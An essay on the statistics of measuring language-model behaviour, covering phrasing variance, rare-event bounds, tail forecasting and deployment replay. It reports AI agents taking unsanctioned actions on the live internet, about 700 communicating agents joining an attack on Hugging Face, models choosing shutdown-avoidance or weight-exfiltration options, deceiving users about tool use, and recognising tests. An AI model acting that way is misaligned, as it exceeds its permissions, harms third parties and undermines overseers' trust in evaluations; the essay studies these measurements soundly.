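Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 to half of all phrasings of a question, and with probability 0.25 to the other half. If users choose every phrasing equally often, 60% of the answers across all instances will be "yes". Gaps nearly this large occur, for example, between the "should" and "should not" versions of the robbery dilemma.

Both kinds of phrasing lie 0.35 from the average, so the between-prompt variance is 0.35², or 0.1225. A yes/no answer with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the first kind and 0.1875 for the second, so the mean within-prompt variance is 0.1175. The between-prompt and mean within-prompt variances add up to 0.24, the variance of a single answer from a randomly chosen instance.

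If a tester makes T calls and sends each phrasing M times, the error variance of the average is:

(M × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance) / T

This is the earlier formula for choosing between repeats and new prompts, rewritten for a fixed number of calls. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same expression for a different measurement and notes that M = 1 always gives the smallest error. The table applies the formula to 100 calls.

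| How the tester spends 100 calls | Standard error (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1 phrasing, 100 times | 0.35 |
| 10 phrasings, 10 times each | 0.12 |
| 50 phrasings, twice each | 0.06 |
| 100 phrasings, once each | 0.05 |

A million calls to a single phrasing would still leave a standard error of 0.35, and the tester could not detect it from the repeats. After 100 calls, a tester who happened to pick a phrasing of the first kind would see about 95% "yes" and, judging by the repeats alone, report a range of roughly 91% to 99%. With the other kind, the range would be roughly 17% to 33%, and neither range contains the true figure of 60%.

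The formula assumes that new phrasings take no effort to produce and that the tester draws them the way users do. If 80 of the tester's 100 phrasings came from the first kind, the expected result would be 81% "yes", and adding more phrasings chosen the same way would not correct that figure.

Measurements of real tests broadly agree with the calculation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to divide a budget among test items, wordings and repeats. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. Making each call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new items first and new wordings later. This is similar to the factor of √3, or about 1.7, by which the standard error grows when the same budget covers a third as many items.

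How much the prompt matters also depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produced. Repeated sampling explained 11% and 34%, respectively. Given these shares, asking one prompt 100 times would produce more error than asking 100 prompts once for both measures, about nine times as much for originality and about 3.5 times as much for the number of ideas.

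Testers rarely know beforehand how much of the variance comes from phrasing and how much from sampling. Sending each of 50 phrasings twice lets them estimate both from the same data, and raises the standard error in the example only from 0.05 to 0.06.

### From the average to one instance

Suppose the tester now knows that the fleet answers "yes" 60% of the time. The best guess about any one instance is "yes", which will be wrong 40% of the time. A tester who also knows the phrasing can guess "yes" for the first kind and "no" for the second, and will be right 95% and 75% of the time, or 85% on average. The remaining 15% error is due to chance, so more testing can't reduce it.

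In a real conversation, a model's answers depend on the rest of the context as well as the phrasing. In several studies, for example, earlier discussion shifted models' answers. If an instance kept to one of several latent orderings throughout a conversation, its first few choices would help predict the rest, but nobody has yet shown that instances do this.

Predicting how many instances in a fleet will say "yes" requires knowing whether their answers are *independent*, meaning that one instance's answer doesn't change the probabilities of another's. Answers from separate conversations are independent once the contexts are fixed, because the software draws each answer separately. If 10,000 instances each receive a phrasing at random, and the probability of "yes" averages 60% across phrasings, about 6,000 will say "yes", with a standard deviation of only 49.

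But instances often share part of their context. If all 10,000 run inside one product whose system prompt fixes the phrasing, about 9,500 or about 2,500 will say "yes", depending on which kind of phrasing it uses. With 20 equally popular products, each with its own randomly chosen phrasing, the overall share of "yes" answers would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around 60%. The accuracy of the prediction here depends far more on the number of different contexts than on the number of runs.

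A tester who knows which products exist can avoid this problem by testing each one and weighting the results by how much each product is used. Instances that read each other's output are harder to handle, because one answer can alter the next.

### What shared weights make possible

These calculations also support a more optimistic view of inconsistency. Instances of a model share their weights, so a measurement of how often the model outputs "yes" in a given context applies to every instance in that context, until the company changes the model or its settings. Predicting what 10,000 employees will do is harder, because each has their own habits and opinions, and an interviewer learns little about the others by talking to one.

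Such measurements are inexpensive and can be very precise: ten thousand calls in one context give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Testers can take them before release and repeat them without earlier questions affecting the answers. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time is inconsistent, but its answers across many instances may be easier to predict than those of a group of people who each hold firm views.

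Shared weights solve only part of the problem, though. The fleet's rate is:

R = Σ w(c) p(c), summed over contexts c

Here p(c) is the probability of "yes" in context c, and w(c) is the share of the fleet's conversations with that context. Repeated tests measure p(c) for the contexts the tester tries, but not w(c), which depends on what users and operators do. A company can estimate w(c) from its logs, while an outside tester usually has to guess.

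Instances that share weights also share faults. If an unusual request leads one instance to give dangerous advice, every other instance that receives the request in the same context is equally likely to give such advice. A group of human advisers would be less likely to share a weakness like this.

### Answers too rare to appear in a test

Even an accurate average can give almost no information about an answer that appears once in a thousand conversations. If an answer has probability p in each of k independent runs, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

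If a model gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that 100 tests will miss it. In 10,000 runs by users, the answer will almost certainly appear at least once, and about ten times on average.

If 300 independent tests produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing none. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate this limit. When n tests produce no events, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

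| Tests with no event | Highest rate still plausible | Events this allows in 10,000 runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one event, the tester needs three times as many clean tests as there will be runs, which is impossible for a fleet that handles billions of conversations.

The bound also requires prompts drawn from real use. Repeating one prompt 300 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only. At the extreme, a model behaves well on 999 prompts in 1,000 and always fails on the other, so a tester could repeat any of the 999 indefinitely without finding the fault.

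Two fleets of model instances can carry different risks even if they have the same average rate of harmful answers. Suppose every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer in the first fleet, while in the second, one prompt in 100 always produces one and the rest never do. Testing with random prompts, each sent once, cannot distinguish the two fleets. But if a user picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% in the first fleet and 1% in the second.

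Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate this spread by sending each prompt several times. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1, to the counts, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the curve. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real samples per prompt. They assume that every attempt is an independent draw with a fixed probability, so the method does not cover a user who uses each refusal to adjust the next request, and it would not cover agents that learn from one another.

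### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

A test can provide information about the risk of harmful answers even if it produces none. Two prompts may both have produced only harmless answers, although the probability of a harmful one was 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in a billion for the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast events that never occurred in the test.

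They begin with a sample of queries and find each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They then convert each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the sample and fit a straight line to them:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, and converting that score back gives a probability. The line has some theoretical support because the highest values from many common distributions follow a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale.

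Along the line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same number. If the one-in-100 query in a test has a probability of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 1%, that number is two thirds.

| How rare the query is | Probability that it produces the behaviour (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (from the test) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
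| 1 in 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26% (forecast) |

The same method yields three forecasts. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once if the model answers each query once. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.01%, the chance of at least one event is 63%.

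### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information from two Claude models and their base versions. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and used sets of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

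A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% counts as a success if the true probability is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The average error was also large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average errors were below 2 percentage points in absolute terms.

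Another experiment comes closer to stated values. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. Claude then answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its weights or other important information elsewhere. The researchers forecast how likely Claude would be to choose the misaligned option under the most extreme system prompt.

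The forecast was off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. It was harder to predict what share of system prompts would make the model favour the misaligned option, and those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The tests used synthetic forced choices, and Jones and colleagues caution that Claude might act differently on open-ended prompts.

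The method also requires many model calls when testers cannot read probabilities from the model. A tester needs thousands of answers to the same query to tell a probability of 0.1% from zero. Repeating prompts is a poor way to measure an average, but it is worthwhile here because the forecast depends on the probabilities of individual queries. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of calls by dropping queries whose probabilities are clearly not among the highest.

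### Queries the test set never contained

Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same pool. They acknowledge that real users may adapt their queries or use a model in new settings, but they did not test either case.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same pool, a small test may contain none of the queries that matter. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million conversations. A test of a million prompts would probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. The highest scores in the test would then come from ordinary prompts, and a line extrapolated from them may be far from the scores of the rare type.

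Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Random error cannot easily explain this result, because they show that the usual fitting method tends to forecast too high when the tail is straight. The tails probably curved upwards, or the small samples lacked the riskiest prompts.

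The paper proposes training the model so that the line fits better. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which is a factor of about 8 in the error itself. The improvement was much smaller on the toxic prompts.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare events in stages instead of extrapolating. They find the prompts in a random sample that produce the most extreme replies, then search near those prompts for even more extreme replies, recording the fraction kept at each stage. If each of three stages keeps the top tenth, the final group has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method estimated the probabilities of very long replies with as few as 200 model calls.

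Those probabilities apply to prompts that a second language model helps to generate, and they varied substantially when Eshra and colleagues changed that model. The researchers warn against reading the probabilities as rates in deployment. They chose their own w(c) in the formula for the fleet's rate, which allows a fair comparison between models but not a prediction about users.

### Replaying real conversations

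A developer with access to past conversations can test a new model on the mix of contexts found in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model.

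Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), this gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates. The logarithms of the two rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release.

The correlation makes the method look better than it is. A log-scale correlation would be just as high if every prediction were ten times too low. A high correlation is also easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and stay so from one model to the next. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model worked about as well overall. The replay method beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no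 better.

The replays were more useful where behaviour changed. They beat the simple guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. Across all the releases, they correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. A developer needs advance warning mainly about changes, so these results are better evidence for the method than the correlation is.

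The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was about "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

They traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the replay system and the real service. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 should have reproduced the real rates, but it did not. Using conversations from the older model instead of the new one caused less error. Without the technical differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The assumption that test and deployment prompts match therefore held fairly well between these releases. It might fail if a new model's abilities led people to use it differently.

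Models can often recognise a test, which is another reason to use prompts that match real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The questionnaires and forced choices in studies of stated values are probably just as easy to recognise. If models answer differently when they recognise a test, the results of those studies may differ from what users see, however many phrasings the studies include.

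Outside testers can use public conversations, with some loss of accuracy. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

Replay can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million; the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They measured misbehaviour, not opinions, so their results do not show that replay predicts stated values. A developer could test whether it does by replaying conversations in which users asked moral or political questions.

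### Two groups of agents

Counts from two incidents in July 2026 show how many agents in a group took unauthorised actions. The agents were acting under unusual conditions, so the counts don't estimate how often a model states a bad value. But they show how much a rate depends on which runs people count together.

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test of seven models. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI found 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the remaining nine runs must have involved Mythos 5.

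| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% range if runs were independent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The overall figure of 8% describes none of these models. It depends on how many runs each one received, just as an average over phrasings depends on which phrasings the tester chose. At the rates in the table, a test of only ten independent runs would miss the behaviour about 10% of the time with Mythos 5 and about 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol.

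The ranges understate the real uncertainty because the runs were not fully independent, as some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also says the test conditions do not reflect how the public can use these models, and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

The other group was much larger, and its members communicated. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

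| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the board once the attack was under way | 533 | Over 90% |
| All agents on the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | Under 4% (calculated) |

All three shares describe the same event. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never took part in the board, so they lacked the context in which joining became likely. A test of isolated agents would have covered the common context but missed the one in which nearly every agent joined.

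The instances in the group were also not identical. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The 58% figure therefore covers at least two sets of weights.

Communication between agents makes the figure even less reliable for predicting what the next group will do. If 1,200 independent agents each had a 58% chance of joining, the number joining would have a standard deviation of about 17, and nearly every repeat of the episode would produce between 650 and 750. When agents influence one another, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' decisions. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the standard deviation from 17 to about 190.

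Nobody can estimate that correlation from a single episode, because the 1,200 decisions came from one connected chain of events. In another run, the agents might never have found the board, or nearly all of them might have joined. To predict how such a group will behave, testers would have to run many separate groups and treat each group as one observation.
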